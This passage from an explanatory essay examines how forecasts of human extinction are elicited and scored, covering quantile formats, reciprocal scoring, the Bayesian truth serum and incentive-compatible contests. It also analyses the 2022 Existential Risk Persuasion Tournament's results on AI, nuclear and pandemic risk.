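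The defence that experts have considered views also applies better to people who had worked on a risk before they entered a tournament about it than to the AI Impacts respondents. Few of those respondents had a particular interest in the subject, so their 5% could be as sensitive to the answer format as the public's. When Karger spoke to Rodriguez in 2024, the institute hadn't yet tried the "1 in X" format on either experts or superforecasters.

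### Fixing the probability and asking for the quantity

A more radical change is to stop asking for probabilities. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, presented in 2024, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, including Karger, compared two ways of forecasting a quantity. One question was about the exchange rate between the US dollar and the Russian rouble on a given day. In the probability format, people divided 100% among five ranges, from "less than 80" to "95 or more". In the quantile format, the researchers fixed the probabilities and people supplied the values. They first gave a rate that the outcome had only a 5% chance of being at or below, then did the same for 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%.

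The study's 1,147 participants were recruited online and took part in seven surveys, five of them on forecasting. Zhu and colleagues wanted to know how reliably each format identified good forecasters. The correlation between participants' accuracy in the first and last forecasting surveys was 0.58 for quantiles and 0.26 for probabilities. Accuracy in the middle three explained 66% of the variation in accuracy in the other two for quantiles, but only 17% for probabilities.

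Simulations suggested a reason. Scores in the probability format bunch together when the outcome falls where most people expected, which hides differences in skill. If the outcome is a surprise, only poor forecasters who happened to put extreme probabilities on the right range can get a perfect score.

Some respondents evidently misunderstood the question in the quantile format. Their five values should have risen from the 5% point to the 95% point, but some entered them in reverse, and others entered values that rose and then fell like a bell curve.

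Extinction is a yes-or-no event, so it has no quantiles. The nearest equivalent is the question that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommended, which fixes a probability and asks for a death toll. The experiment supports this idea only modestly, because its smallest fixed probability was 5% and it showed that quantiles were better at identifying skilled people, not that they made forecasts more accurate.

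### Spread, zeros and averages

The tournament's own data show how much room for such effects there is even when everyone uses the same format. Among 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate of extinction through AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. Grilo's analysis, which converts each forecast for 2100 into a yearly risk, covers superforecasters and experts together:

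| Cause of extinction | Answers of zero (from superforecasters) | 95th percentile divided by 5th | Highest average divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 5 (5) | 67,600 | 12 |
| AI | 7 (6) | 489,000 | 22 |
| Nuclear war | 10 (8) | 5,760 | 22 |
| Natural causes, without pathogens | 9 (6) | 66,500 | 179 |

The last two columns leave out the zeros. The final column compares the median, the mean and two geometric means of the same forecasts. For natural causes, an analyst could make the estimated risk 179 times larger just by choosing a different average.

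Superforecasters gave 25 of the 31 zeros, although they made up only about half of the participants. Some may have thought extinction impossible, while others may have rounded down a tiny number. Both answers appear as 0% on a percentage scale. Nobody can write zero in the "1 in X" format, because no X is large enough, so someone who answered 0% would have to write something like 1 in a trillion.

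That difference changes the average. Without the seven zeros, the geometric mean for AI corresponds to a risk of about 0.43% by 2100. If those seven people had each written 1 in a trillion instead, it would have been about 0.16%, though the median would barely have changed. The percentage format lets an analyst discard their answers as unusable, while the "1 in X" format gives the same opinions more influence on the mean than anyone else's.

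There is reason to doubt that a number like 1 in a trillion describes anyone's full uncertainty. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If *A* stands for the argument being sound, the overall probability of extinction *E* is

$$P(E)=P(E\mid A)\,P(A)+P(E\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

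Suppose a forecaster's argument implies an extinction risk of 1 in a trillion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, and a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction if it is. The possibility of error alone then contributes a risk of 1 in a million, which is a million times the risk the argument implies. It is also 15 times the public's 1 in 15 million, so a respondent who allowed for that much error couldn't consistently give so low an answer. Allowing for that much error doesn't support an answer of 5% either, since 5% is 50,000 times higher than 1 in a million.

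## The reciprocal scoring experiment: paying forecasters to predict each other

Nobody will know whether extinction has happened in time to reward accurate forecasts of it. One alternative, which economists call peer prediction, is to score forecasts against other people's forecasts, which are already available. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) explains it as rewarding a person's report for how well it predicts another person's report, when nobody can check either against the facts.

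In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a forecasting method and tested it. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two teams that have no contact with each other. Team members can share evidence and argue, but each submits their own forecast. The organiser finds each team's median and pays every forecaster according to the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median. If that median is 2%, someone who said 6% is four points away and someone who said 3% is one point away, so the first person's penalty is sixteen times as large. The organiser can pay everyone as soon as both teams finish, even if the question is about 2100.

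The method relies on the truth being a Schelling point for the two teams, which is an answer that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if all the forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the stable Schelling point.

### When honest work pays best

Forecasters who are paid to predict each other can also agree on an answer other than their best estimate. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three agree. Once they have settled on any of these numbers, nobody gains by changing their answer alone, which makes each of the three outcomes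 an equilibrium in game theory.

Several assumptions rule out the lazy equilibria. Anna always does the serious work, and Bob and Charlie know that somebody does. The prize is worth the effort. Everyone who does the work also expects the others who do it to reach the same answer (a "common prior"). Under these assumptions, Bob and Charlie can win only by doing the work themselves. The common prior is hard to accept for extinction risk, since people who have studied the subject for years still disagree widely.

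A more formal version gives each forecaster a total penalty of

$$\alpha(f-\theta)^2+\pi(f-\bar f)^2+C(e)$$

Here *f* is the forecast, *θ* is the truth, *f̄* is the average of everyone's forecasts and *C*(*e*) is the cost of effort. The weight *α* is how much the forecaster cares about the truth for its own sake, and *π* is the size of the prize for matching the others. The penalty is smallest when

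$$f=\frac{\alpha\,E[\theta]+\pi\,E[\bar f]}{\alpha+\pi}$$

which is a weighted average of what the forecaster believes and what they expect others to say. In the model, each person has one unbiased piece of evidence about the truth and nothing else to go on. Their best guess of the truth is therefore also their best guess of the average forecast, so honesty costs them nothing. A bigger prize makes them work harder for better evidence.

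This result depends on forecasters having no shared starting point. Suppose they have all read the same published estimate, and each believes the truth lies halfway between that estimate and their own private evidence. Because everyone has seen the published estimate, it is the better guide to what others will say. If forecasters care equally about the prize and the truth, the same algebra gives their private evidence a weight of one third in their forecasts instead of one half. If they care only about the prize, the weight is zero and everyone repeats the published number. This fits an earlier theoretical result by Waggoner and Chen that paying two people to match each other's answers gets them to report what is common knowledge between them.

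### A trial against Brier scoring

In June 2021, Karger and his co-authors asked 1,479 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and new COVID-19 cases in India. Participants answered in the quantile format, giving values for five fixed probabilities from 5% to 95%. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, rushed or gave illogical answers, leaving 1,284 participants.

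The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first competed on Brier scores, which here meant squared distance from the actual figure. The second competed on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters. The top five in each of these groups would win $100. The control group was not scored, and five of its members would win $100 by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

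| Group | People | Error, middle value only | Error, all five values | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

The errors are group medians, scaled so that zero is the control group's mean and one unit is its standard deviation. Lower is better. On the main measure, which uses only the middle value, reciprocal scoring did about as well as Brier scoring (*p* = 0.40), and both beat the control group.

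The Brier group did better when all five values were scored (*p* = 0.03). This measure adds up the five values' squared distances from the outcome, so a forecaster would expect the best result from entering their mean estimate five times. It therefore favours narrow ranges, whether or not the forecaster has good reason to be confident. The Brier group's typical range was narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and about equal on the other two, so its better result is weak evidence that it forecast better.

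A bigger problem is that participants were predicting a panel of superforecasters, not each other. The superforecasters in the study were competing on Brier scores, so their forecasts would be judged against actual outcomes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, considers the design much closer to proxy scoring, in which people try to match a trusted stand-in for the truth, than to reciprocal scoring. The reciprocal group's instructions also said that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible.

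Participants seem to have taken that advice. On seven of the ten questions, the Brier group's median was closer to the superforecasters' median than the reciprocal group's was. For new cases in India, the superforecasters' median was about 75,000, compared with 118,000 in the Brier group and 122,000 in the reciprocal group. People who could win money by predicting superforecasters apparently just forecast the event, perhaps because they did not know how superforecasters' answers would differ from their own, which they could look up for extinction questions.

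### Thirteen policies against COVID-19

The second study did have skilled teams predict each other. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records. The forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, then estimated them again for 13 policy options (11 single policies and two bundles). The tournament lasted two weeks, and forecasters worked alone for the first four days.

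For each policy, the forecasters had to assume that the government introduced it immediately. Without that instruction, someone who thought a mask mandate would save lives might still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when an epidemic is bad.

The two teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020. They expected the most from combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they thought would prevent more than 40,000 deaths that year. They ranked a $20 billion prize for a vaccine last.

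The agreement did not make the forecasts accurate. The median forecast without any new policy was about 280,000 deaths in 2020, but the country reported just under 379,000. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, with a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but the count had reached about 317,000 by the end of September.

Nobody can check the estimated effects of the policies in the same way, because we can't observe what would have happened in 2020 under different policies. Later research also found that banning large gatherings does relatively little, as the forecasters had estimated. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. In their 2022 proposal for tournaments on existential risk, Karger and colleagues acknowledge that teams may agree because they share the same misconceptions.

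### How the prize hides dissent

Suppose a forecaster believes the risk of extinction is 5% but expects the other team's median, which is the scoring target, to be 0.5%. They would expect an answer of 5% to miss by 4.5 percentage points. If they care only about the prize, they should report 0.5%, and nobody will learn that they disagreed.

If they also care about the truth, the formula above gives a report of 2.75% when the truth and the prize matter equally, and 0.95% when the prize matters nine times as much as the truth. In the model, a larger prize improves forecasts by encouraging effort, but here it also moves the forecast further from what the person believes.

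In the worst case, all the members of both teams privately believe 5% but wrongly expect everyone else to say 0.5%. They all report 0.5%, so both medians are 0.5% and everyone wins the full prize. The organiser sees two independent teams agree exactly on a number that none of their members believes. The error can also go the other way, if people who believe 0.5% wrongly expect others to give higher estimates.

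The scale used to measure distance can change the answer. A forecaster who thinks the other group's median is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5% should expect the best score from reporting 2.55% under squared distance, but about 0.7% if that distance is measured on a logarithmic scale.

There is some evidence of this behaviour in the COVID-19 study. Of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their exact beliefs, by about 15% on average. Seven had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if they thought it inaccurate, and four had suspected the other group was biased. A 15% adjustment is small, but these forecasters had epidemic models and daily death counts to work from. On extinction, a forecaster's own belief may be ten times higher or lower than what they expect others to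 say.

Karger and colleagues propose using large teams to address the problem of private information. If a forecaster finds an obscure article and thinks each person on a team of 50 has a 10% chance of finding it too, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The forecaster can then safely use what they have learned. This works for facts that somebody else can find, but it doesn't help a forecaster who has read the same arguments as everyone else and finds them more convincing.

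The 2022 proposal also relies on forecasters not knowing the other team's leanings. Karger and colleagues warn that the logic fails if forecasters can use a stereotype of the other team instead of doing research. That ignorance is now harder to ensure for extinction questions because the 2022 tournament's results are public. Anyone predicting superforecasters' answers can start from 1% and knows that others can too, which makes 1% a focal answer whether or not it is a good estimate.

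Forecasters could also cheat by agreeing on a number with a friend on the opposite team and skipping the research. The researchers suggest keeping team membership anonymous, monitoring discussions, and using more than two teams or scoring people against randomly chosen individuals. These measures may be less effective among extinction-risk specialists, because many people in that small field know each other.

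A better way to protect dissent is to ask forecasters for both their own forecast of the event and their prediction of the other team's median. The 2022 proposal calls this shadowing. Only the prediction can earn a quick reward, but a forecaster who believes the risk is 5% and expects the other team's median to be 0.5% can report both numbers.

### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, also asks people for their own answer and a prediction of everyone else's, but it rewards both. Respondents choose from a list of answers and estimate what share of people will choose each one. The score for an answer is

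$$\ln\frac{\text{share of people who gave it}}{\text{share that people predicted}}$$

with the predictions combined by a geometric mean. Respondents earn a separate score for accurate predictions.

Suppose the question is whether the risk of extinction is above 1%. Everyone predicts that 15% of people will say yes, but 30% do. Each person who says yes scores ln(0.30/0.15), about 0.69, and each person who says no scores ln(0.70/0.85), about −0.19. People in the minority score higher because their view was more common than predicted, whereas reciprocal scoring would have paid them to hide it.

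People have a reason to answer honestly because they reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the risk is above 1% will usually expect more people to share that belief than someone who disagrees would. They should therefore expect the group to underestimate how common their view is, so their true answer is the one most likely to score well.

The method also needs a common prior and many respondents. It can fail if a view is well known. If news coverage led everyone to predict that 40% would say yes, the same 30% would each score −0.29 for saying so. Karger and colleagues cite experiments in which the method made online survey answers more honest. But honest answers can still be wrong, and a group of sincere people who know nothing about a risk could score as well as a group of experts.

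### Prizes for coming first

Reciprocal scoring can push forecasters towards agreement, while ordinary tournaments often push them apart. Proper scoring rules reward honesty when forecasters want the best expected score. But most tournaments give prizes only to those at the top of the ranking, and both scored groups in the 2021 trial were told that theirs would too. Competitors then want to maximise their chance of finishing first, which can require a forecast that differs from what they believe.

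*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters and one event. One believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the other reports 90%. If the first forecaster honestly reports 80%, they win only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. Reporting 95% instead worsens their expected Brier score by 0.0225 but raises their perceived chance of winning to 80%, because they then win if the event happens.

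With extinction, the same incentive pushes forecasts towards zero. A forecaster who believes the risk is 1%, and whose rival has said 0.5%, can win with an honest forecast only if humanity dies out. By saying 0.4%, they win if humanity survives. The rival then has the same reason to go lower.

People do play tournaments this way. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. He said he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five. Forecasters also earned superforecaster status by rank, so some may have earned it partly through bold forecasts that happened to be right, though that can't explain their accuracy in later years.

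*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) adds that some public platforms, including Good Judgment Open, use a scoring rule that isn't proper. The paper's suggestions include paying a group according to its joint score, which gives members a reason to share what they know, and keeping winners anonymous so that nobody distorts a forecast for fame.

Witkowski and his co-authors prove that no contest can give strict incentives for honesty if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. Such a contest has only a finite number of possible results, while a forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, so some false reports must do just as well as the truth. Their solution is a lottery called ELF, in which better forecasts earn a better chance of winning. With *n* forecasters, the chance that forecaster *i* wins is

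$$\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n}\left(R_i-\text{average }R\text{ of the others}\right)$$

where *R* is one minus the Brier penalty. Everyone starts with an equal chance, which rises or falls with their score relative to the others'. In the example above, the forecaster who believes 80% expects a 50.5% chance of winning from an honest report and 49.4% from reporting 95%.

ELF rewards honest forecasts, but as a result the best forecaster often loses. With a single event and *n* forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, which is 2% in a field of 100. A second version, I-ELF, runs a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of events grows.

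Both lotteries need known outcomes to pick a winner. A designer could score forecasts against another team's median instead. The lottery would still remove the incentive to stand out, but forecasters would have an incentive to conform. Like the Brier score, the lotteries also barely penalise errors near zero. With two forecasters, someone who believes 0.1% and reports 1% lowers their chance of winning by only 0.004 percentage points. The logarithmic score would penalise that error more heavily, but its penalties are unlimited. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, if honest reporting is strictly the best strategy in a contest, the contest cannot always give the more accurate forecasters a better chance of winning when accuracy is measured by such a score.

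## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It used reciprocal scoring to forecast human extinction, the subject the method's designers had in mind. It also put superforecasters and specialists on the same teams and offered them money to persuade each other. Morris recalls that the organisers had expected discussion to bring people's forecasts closer together.

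Karger and Philip Tetlock applied for funding in the summer of 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. Many people cited his figures, although they were one person's judgment. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he and Tetlock couldn't find any systematic attempt to ask a large group about all the main risks at once.

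### Who took part

The tournament had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, who wrote a summary of the AI results with the institute, swaps these two numbers. That must be a mistake, because the same summary includes answers on AI from 88 superforecasters.

The organisers wrote to many superforecasters personally and advertised on the forum that superforecasters use to arrange joint projects. Two analysts independently sorted the expert applicants by their publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements. The 80 experts came from several fields, so few specialised in any one risk. About 30 specialised in AI and about ten in nuclear war. The experts' median for AI risk comes only from the AI specialists, while their median for total risk comes from all the experts.

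### Four stages and 59 questions

In the first stage, participants made their forecasts alone. In the second, they joined teams of either superforecasters or experts from every field, and could revise their answers after discussion. In the third, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams. In the fourth, each team read the other teams' forecasts and the reasons for them. All discussion was in writing on an online platform. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament and together wrote more than five million words.

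Every participant had to forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also got a random selection from 45 questions about nearer or more specific events, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost by 2024, or when an AI system would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, and their definition of an existential catastrophe caused by AI was three pages long.

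The funders worried that questions about the deadliest engineered pathogens might spread dangerous information. Participants in the tournament therefore forecast only pandemics that would kill more than 1% of the world's population. The institute asked about deadlier pandemics in a survey afterwards, so nobody debated those forecasts.

Participants could earn money in several ways. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) explains that prizes for questions about 2024 and 2030 depend on what happens and are paid only after those dates. For later years, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which judged participants on how well they predicted both the superforecasters' and the experts' forecasts. It collected participants' own forecasts separately. Participants could also win cash prizes if their teammates voted their comments and explanations the most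 useful.

Participants had no money at stake on their own forecasts for 2100. They could win prizes for arguing persuasively, but they earned nothing for changing their own minds.

### The medians

The table gives the final medians. Its last column divides the experts' figure for 2100 by the superforecasters'.

| Event | Superforecasters: 2030; 2050; 2100 | Domain experts: 2030; 2050; 2100 | Ratio for 2100 |
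|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, any cause | 0.01%; 0.3%; 1% | 2100: 6% | 6 |
| Extinction through AI | 0.0001%; 0.03%; 0.38% | 0.02%; 1.1%; 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction through nuclear war | 0.001%; 0.01%; 0.074% | 2100: 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from natural causes, without pathogens | 0.0004%; 0.0014%; 0.0043% | 2100: 0.004% | 0.9 |
| Global catastrophe, any cause | 0.85%; 3.85%; 9.05% | 2100: 20% | 2.2 |
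| Global catastrophe through AI | 0.01%; 0.73%; 2.13% | 0.35%; 5%; 12% | 5.6 |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people | 0.25%; 1.5%; 4% | 1.22%; 8%; 10.25% | 2.6 |
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% of people | 0.5%; 1.69%; 3.62% | 1%; 5%; 8.14% | 2.2 |

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was the most likely cause of a global catastrophe by 2100, at 4%, nearly twice their figure for AI. In the later survey, they put the chance of a pathogen killing more than a tenth of humanity at 0.8% for engineered pathogens and 1% for natural ones. Their figures for extinction were 0.01% for engineered pathogens and 0.0018% for natural ones.

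The gap between the two groups, in percentage points, was largest for AI, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Their estimates for 2100 differ by 9.9 points for a global catastrophe caused by AI, 2.6 points for extinction caused by AI, and about half a point for extinction caused by nuclear war.

The gap between experts and superforecasters on AI stands out much less when it is expressed as a ratio. The experts' figure for extinction through nuclear war is 7.4 times the superforecasters', which is almost the same ratio as for AI. The ratio is larger for biological risks. Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk from new biotechnology 140 times as high as the superforecasters' forecasts imply. The gap in percentage points is widest for AI because both groups thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction,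 and a similar ratio between larger numbers produces a larger difference.

The groups agreed about asteroids, solar flares and other natural causes, where past events give everyone a similar starting point. Karger takes this as a sign that the experts don't exaggerate every small risk. But the groups' agreement doesn't show which of them is right about risks without a historical record.

Judging by the medians, superforecasters and experts disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a global catastrophe, and less about whether such a catastrophe would end in extinction. The superforecasters' median for extinction through AI is 18% of their median for a global catastrophe through AI, and the experts' is 25%. Both groups apparently thought that if AI killed a tenth of humanity, there was a substantial chance it would kill almost everyone. Yet perhaps the most common argument against extinction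 through AI, according to one team's summary, was that it would be very hard to kill all but 5,000 people. Another team pointed out that uncontacted peoples alone number about 10,000.

The superforecasters' median estimates for extinction by 2100 through AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other natural causes add up to 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. Medians for separate causes needn't add up to the median for the total, especially when a few people give very high answers, and some participants may have been allowing for unlisted causes. Even so, the superforecasters' estimate of total risk could be reported as 0.47% or 1%, depending on which questions are used.

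Superforecasters still considered AI important despite their lower probabilities. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear war first only in the final survey, which asked them to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world that spent nothing on any of the risks.

### How far opinions moved

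The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% in the first stage to 3% in the last, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

Only the experts moved towards the other group. The superforecasters' median started far below the experts' and fell slightly. Karger is reluctant to attribute even the experts' shift to persuasion. The shift is statistically significant only if the forecasts are treated as independent, which is doubtful for people who had spent months on the same teams. He also thinks news about growing attention to AI safety may have reassured some experts.

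Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute asked a few of them in May 2023 whether they wanted to change their forecasts, and most didn't.

### Fatigue and poor discussion

One explanation for the lack of agreement is that many participants dropped out, including about 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters. Counting their last forecasts, which can no longer change, makes the group look more stubborn than its active members were, while excluding them can shift the median even if nobody changed their mind.

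Several participants later complained about the tournament online. One said that the discussion was "barely above 'normal Internet person' level" and that only about a third of the team joined in. Another recalled someone predicting that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. A third spent about 90 minutes on one pandemic forecast, often waited more than a week for feedback, and had forgotten the details by then. This participant never felt any connection with the dozen teammates, who were mostly anonymous usernames.

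Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the discussion was moderately productive for a couple of weeks, but it went on for nearly three months. He would have preferred to focus on a few points, such as when AI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would pass human ability, but the organisers asked people to cover at least 15 questions each. His main success in persuading others was with someone who couldn't see how an AI system could ever understand cause and effect. This person began to think the problem might be solvable after McCluskey pointed him to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

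Other participants had better experiences, and one said most of the best discussions came in the later stages. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, which is hard to explain by fatigue. The active participants may have been having the wrong kind of discussion. Several people doubted that comment threads could settle such complicated disagreements, and one had wanted to set up calls.

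Weak incentives may have contributed too. A participant could win the prize for useful comments and score well on predicting others' forecasts without changing their own forecast for 2100. But this can't be the whole explanation, since a good argument often changes people's minds even when they aren't paid to reconsider.

### Different starting points

According to McCluskey, many superforecasters thought the excitement about AI in 2022 was like earlier waves of hype that had ended in disappointment. Someone who starts from that record needs a lot of evidence to conclude that the 2022 excitement was different. Karger describes an exchange in which an expert based a forecast on Ord's book and a superforecaster replied that this was only one philosopher's opinion. Their discussion stalled because they disagreed about what counted as evidence.

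The two groups were closer on AI's abilities than on its effects. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, defined in the question by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The experts expected an AI system to have written three bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters expected this by 2050. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

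The survey after the tournament is a rough test of how much these expectations matter. The institute asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or change the world as profoundly, had arrived by 2070. Separately, it asked them to assume that world output had risen by more than 15% in a single year by then.

| Median for extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
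|---|---|---|---|
| Through AI, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| Assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Assuming growth above 15% by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |

The first row differs from the tournament's main results because it includes only people who answered the survey. Hadshar reads the table as showing that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate of extinction through AI once they assume AGI. But the question about AGI, as quoted in the summary, is about the probability of "human extinction" and doesn't specify a cause. The answers, 1% and 6%, are the same as the medians that superforecasters and experts had given for extinction from any cause without assuming AGI. Some respondents may have been answering about all causes, in which case assuming AGI may have changed their estimates little.

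On either reading, a sixfold gap remains when both groups assume AGI, so disagreement about when it will arrive explains little of the gap. The gap narrows to a factor of three when they assume explosive growth, which suggests that disagreement about how quickly AI would transform the economy explains more. This evidence is weak because only 23 experts answered and most people chose round numbers.

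The disagreement may also reflect a broader difference in outlook, because people who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher estimates for nuclear war and pathogens as well. A general belief that civilisation is fragile, or that governments respond badly to danger, would produce this pattern, but an argument specific to AI would not. A habit of giving high or low numbers for any unlikely event would also produce it.

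### Looking for confirmation

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, favours a more psychological explanation. It argues that forecasts may have moved little because participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions where no outcome would soon embarrass them. The lack of movement would be more puzzling if they had weighed evidence methodically and updated by the rules of probability.

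In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. They also report that these participants overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

Neither finding is strong evidence for confirmatory reasoning. Someone who honestly expects AI to improve exponentially will also make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and extreme ones for 2100. Karger similarly told Rodriguez that it is very hard to tell near the start of a curve whether it will stay flat or take off. He said the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried gave similar answers to the short-run questions.

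How extreme a forecast looks also depends on whether you compare forecasts in percentage points or as ratios. For extinction through AI by 2030, the experts' median was only 0.02 percentage points above the superforecasters', but it was 200 times as high. For extinction through AI by 2100, it was eight times as high. These medians illustrate the effect of the measure, but they compare experts with superforecasters, not the most worried people with everyone else.

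Worried people would also be likely to overestimate others' worry if they treated their own opinion as evidence of what others think, as the Bayesian truth serum assumes people do. Confirmatory reasoning could produce the same error if they mostly read and remembered arguments from people who agreed with them. The explanation may well be right, but these results fit several others.

### Did the better predictors know more?

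The institute uses the term intersubjective accuracy for how well someone predicts other people's forecasts. Among both experts and superforecasters, people who did this better gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. The difference is large for the top fifth of each group:

| AI risk by 2100 | All superforecasters | Top fifth (16 people) | All AI experts | Top fifth (5 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
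| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |
| Global catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |

If skill at predicting other people's forecasts is a sign of general forecasting skill, these lower estimates deserve more weight. The institute and Hadshar cite evidence that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts also tend to be more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds for questions about 2100.

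A simpler explanation for part of the result is that superforecasters knew their own group well. They scored higher than experts overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may have known what their friends would say without knowing any more about AI.

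The scoring could also have favoured low estimates. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at 0.01%, a worried participant puts it at 10%, and each predicts that everyone else will give the same estimate as they do. The sceptic's prediction misses the superforecasters' median by 0.37 percentage points and the experts' by 3. The worried participant's misses them by 9.6 and 7. If the score uses squared distance, as in the 2021 experiment, the worried participant's penalty is about 16 times as large, although neither knows anything about the other forecasters. On a logarithmic scale, the sceptic would do worse, because 0.01% is 38 times lower than the superforecasters' median and 300 times lower than the experts'.

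The five AI experts who best predicted both groups' opinions gave 0.24%, below even the superforecasters' median. They weren't very worried, despite knowing the field. But five people are too few to conclude much from, and they may have predicted well because their own views were already close to the majority's. Later results don't link skill to lower estimates either, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

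### The effective altruism objection

Many of the experts had links to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A critic can reasonably suspect that the experts' 3% estimate reflects the views of a social network more than knowledge of AI.

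The figures for nuclear war don't fit this suspicion well. Ord, one of the movement's best-known thinkers, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1% over the next century. If the tournament's nuclear experts had taken their numbers from the movement, their estimate for extinction alone should have been lower than that, because extinction is a narrower outcome, but they gave 0.55%.

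For AI, the closest comparison is with the AI Impacts surveys, where the median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%, although few respondents had a particular interest in the subject. This suggests that a group can arrive at an estimate of a few percent without being full of effective altruists, and that the superforecasters are the outliers in this comparison.

The movement's estimates may also have influenced participants through the tournament's background material. One reader of the full report counted seven earlier forecasts and surveys of AI risk in that material, four of which gave 5%. A participant whose own estimate was 22% suspected that others hadn't wanted to go above Ord's 10% because they saw it as the highest respectable answer. Another recalled that about an eighth of the group had copied the structure of a calculation by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith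 and filled in their own numbers. But superforecasters could read the same material and gave 0.38%, so the material can't explain the experts' answers unless experts were more inclined to trust it.

A commenter on the institute's announcement gave another reason, besides effective altruism, why the participants were unrepresentative. The commenter argued that spending months on a forecasting tournament is a normal hobby for a superforecaster but a strange choice for a busy specialist. Experts who agreed to it may therefore be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. The commenter suggested recruiting academics from unrelated fields for comparison, because taking part would be an equally strange choice for them.

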